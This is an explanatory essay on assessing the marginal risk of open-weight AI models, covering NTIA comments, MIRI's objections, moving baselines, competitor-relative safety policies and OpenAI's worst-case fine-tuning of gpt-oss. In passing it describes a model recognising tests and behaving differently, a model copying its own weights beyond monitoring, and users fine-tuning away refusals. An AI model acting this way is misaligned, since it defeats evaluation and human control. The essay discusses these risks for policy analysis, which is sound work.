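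Chinese models have become the main point of contention. In July 2026 the US government was considering banning them, and Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign and that none of the signatories sells access to a leading closed model. The signatories and the three companies that didn't sign all had money at stake.

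No general ban had followed by mid-October. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a policy of procurement bans and support for American competitors. The government also hadn't put Chinese open-model companies on its export blacklist over allegations that they had copied American models. In early November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

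Support for American open models was also patchy. In August, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

In 2024 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told NTIA to consider specific policies only once the marginal risk of open models was better understood. In December 2026 it urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, emphasising benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

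## What do risk-focused researchers object to, and how has the framework fared?

On 27 March 2024, Henderson and his co-signatories told NTIA that most new requirements for developers should wait for substantial evidence. The same day, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the dangers of AI that is smarter than people, gave the agency nearly the opposite advice. It argued that developers should release a model's weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm.

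### Who has to prove what?

MIRI thought the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it saw the value of outside research as a reason to make them more open. It wanted to set a precedent for later models, which it expected to be far more capable.

Under MIRI's rule, evaluators, including some from outside the company, would try to get the model to give real help with dangerous tasks such as making biological weapons. If they failed despite trying every feasible enhancement, the developer could have some confidence that the model was safe from misuse. But MIRI doubted that anyone could yet run such a test reliably. Users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, and they can fine-tune it to add abilities the evaluators never saw. A more capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently.

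The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a similar position two days later. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

MIRI's position conflicts directly with the 2024 paper, because Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of marginal risk before governments burden open developers. They usually reply to critics that "marginal" doesn't mean small, but MIRI's case doesn't depend on that misreading.

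A better reply is that MIRI's rule may be impossible to satisfy. MIRI itself wrote that nobody could rule out dangerous abilities even after training, so for powerful models the rule would amount to a ban until the science improved. Society would lose the benefits of those models, including some safety research. MIRI accepted that this would be a real loss and suggested investing in ways for researchers to study advanced models without having the weights.

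The two sides therefore disagreed less about the models of 2024 than about what to do when evidence is missing. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for phishing, because early harm would be limited and email providers could respond. It is much harder to defend for engineered pandemics, because the first clear evidence might be a pandemic. The paper's framework rightly separates misuse vectors, but its policy advice calls for much the same kind of evidence however severe the potential harm.

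### Takeover and other risks without a precedent

MIRI's greatest fear is that people will lose control of AI, possibly leading to human extinction. It says this could happen if a model copied its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. MIRI thought major developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but smaller or less careful groups with the same weights probably wouldn't. It added that 2024 models likely couldn't copy themselves this way.

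Kapoor and colleagues leave out takeover scenarios as speculative, so the objection fairly describes a gap in their paper. Others doubt that marginal risk suits such scenarios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which cites their paper, recommends using marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new ones, such as rogue AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then how much they add, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

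That is true if the baseline is a world without AI. But an analyst can still ask whether a model is more likely to escape human control if its weights are public than if one company guards them. MIRI's point about careless groups is an argument of this kind, though it is hard to find evidence for an answer.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, leaves out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes the problem worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in a narrow scope. MIRI would presumably answer that nobody should expect evidence yet about systems more capable than today's, and that the weights may already be public by the time it exists.

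Unknown kinds of misuse pose a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues admit that an analyst can't apply their six steps to a harm nobody has thought of. Developers can partly address this by releasing a model in stages, to progressively larger groups, so that unexpected harms appear while they can still halt the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention of staged release in the technical reports of the leading open models it examined, including the ten most popular language model families of 2025. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights is a more recent exception. A delay of that length can reveal some problems, but MIRI worried about abilities that users discover much later.

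### A baseline that moves

Suppose developers release a series of models, each of which raises the risk of some attack by 5% over the level left by the one before. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 63% higher than it was originally (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and after fifteen it has more than doubled.

For the tenth model, an analyst would report the full 63% against a pre-AI baseline, meaning a world without modern AI systems, but 5% against a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen introduced these terms in a 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the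 total risk became unacceptable. They asked developers to state their baseline, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it gets too high.

Percentage increases can also mislead, because the same percentage adds far more cases of a common harm than of a rare one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares a 5% rise in heart attack deaths with a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, and recommends stating the increase in absolute terms.

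*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection specifically to open models. It accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but objects to making an open release depend on a comparison with the developer's last model, calling this a "slippery slope". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is milder, presenting marginal risk as one way to assess open models, with the same warning about small increases. The works it cites for this approach include NTIA's report and a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper that Henderson co-authored.

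David Krueger, an AI professor who founded Evitable, a campaign against the race to build superintelligence, rejects the concept altogether. Krueger asks whether a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic should be allowed to continue because another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger also points out that a developer can make each increase look smaller by taking smaller steps. In the illustration above, twenty steps of about 2.5% would produce the same total increase as ten steps of 5%.

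A reader who replied to Krueger offered a grimmer hypothetical. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Marginal risk can therefore be small because the existing risk is already very high.

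Krueger criticized the use of marginal risk as an accepted excuse, and said he didn't know where the idea came from in AI policy. The criticism is only partly fair to Kapoor and colleagues. Their framework lets an analyst use several baselines, including web search and a hypothetical one, and its second step is to state how much risk already exists. Someone who repeated that step honestly for each of the ten models would notice the risk rising. The requirement that a risk go beyond what existing open models allow came from NTIA. Still, the paper includes no instruction to keep one baseline fixed or to add up the increases, and it sets no limit on the total.

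There is also good reason to use a post-AI baseline, because withholding a model protects people very little if an equivalent dangerous ability is already in weights that nobody can recall. A government needs a fixed baseline to see how dangerous AI has become and know when to act. It also needs the moving, post-AI baseline to see what a particular release would change and whether stopping it would help. If it uses only the moving baseline, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous total.

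### Companies that measure themselves against rivals

The clearest examples of a moving baseline come from the companies' own safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research group GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen organisations that had published such policies by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

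Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision, but OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to stay more protective than the other developer, and to lower its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm didn't rise meaningfully.

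Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the argument reliably, though it sounds reasonable, since one company's precautions achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model elsewhere. To apply it, a company would have to know how capable the rival model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies struggle to establish either for their own models. Even if a company judges both correctly, the total risk may still rise. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people using models that give it, and someone may combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

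They say standards could then slip if many companies lowered their safeguards at once after a single defection, or if small increases in risk accumulated unnoticed. They also find the practice strange compared with other industries, since an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

They object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They call marginal risk in general "a sensible approach" and cite Kapoor and colleagues' paper among the works that helped spread it. But the choice of baseline matters for open models because an open model's weak safeguards are permanent, and Microsoft's policy explicitly includes available open models in its comparison. One careless open release could therefore give other companies a lasting reason to do less about safety.

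A fixed limit on total risk would help prevent this, but the companies hadn't set one that outsiders could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms others could verify. It also marked Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

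### OpenAI tests the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open language models since GPT-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried before the release to estimate what an attacker could do with the larger one. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about an open model's risk because users can remove the refusals.

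Wallace and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the result with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

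The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. It scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The altered model was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

After the extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often by a small margin. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly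 advancing the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is much closer to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for than most of the studies they reviewed. It specifies an attacker and baselines, and measures the difference. It also tests a deliberately altered model, which a comparison of the released versions would miss. The "High" threshold gives some protection against a moving baseline because it doesn't fall when competitors release something dangerous.

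Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets round o3's safeguards. If the safeguards on the public version stop some attackers, an open model of similar ability adds more risk than this comparison shows. Kapoor and colleagues had warned analysts to examine how well a closed service's safeguards work.

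The study also covers only part of the risk, because it measures what a model can do in tests but doesn't estimate how many people would attempt an attack or whether controls on biological materials would stop them. And OpenAI was assessing its own product. Still, few other developers have published anything comparable. Casper, Henderson, Bommasani and others reviewed leading open models for *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and gpt-oss was the only one for which they knew of published pre-release tests of this kind.

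### What later frameworks kept and changed

Concordia AI and Z.AI develop the idea further in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They tell developers to compare a new open model with existing tools and closed models, as Kapoor and colleagues did. But they also call for an analysis of the worst that someone could do with an altered version, and they set "red lines", such as specified levels of biological danger, at which a developer should suspend the release. They also want developers to review periodically whether a series of acceptable releases has created too much risk in total.

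These additions answer much of the criticism about the moving baseline, but the scheme's testing tiers bring the problem back. A model that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it gets standard tests, and one well below it gets lighter checks. As closed models improve, a model of the same ability will face less scrutiny each year. The red lines keep this from going too far, but only if developers can tell when a model has crossed one.

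Assessing the risks of open models remains difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst behaviour of a model that people can realistically tamper with. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline, which was the main criticism in the 2024 paper.

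Henderson and Bommasani co-authored both the 2024 paper and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The later paper cites the earlier one when it calls the added risk of open models unclear. It also urges researchers and policymakers to stay open to evidence that some models could pose large risks if released, and says that some might enable acute misuse even with safeguards. This is compatible with the 2024 paper but gives the possibility of large risks more prominence. Their co-authors on the later paper include Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, both known for warning about severe AI risks, so researchers no longer divide neatly into two camps over how much risk openness adds.

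### The shrinking gap

In its 2024 comment, MIRI roughly estimated, from a single comparison, that open models trailed the best closed ones by about two years. The gap is now much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year in February 2026, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described it as only several months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 biology test on which the best open and closed models scored close to each other and within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

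Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary by test, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber skills. But the gap is now small enough to change what a comparison between them has to measure.

In early 2024 an open model was usually much weaker than the best closed one, which limited the risk it could add. When the two are nearly equal, the added risk depends mainly on how many attackers the closed model's safeguards and monitoring would have stopped. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest this number could be large, at least among attackers who rely on simple techniques.
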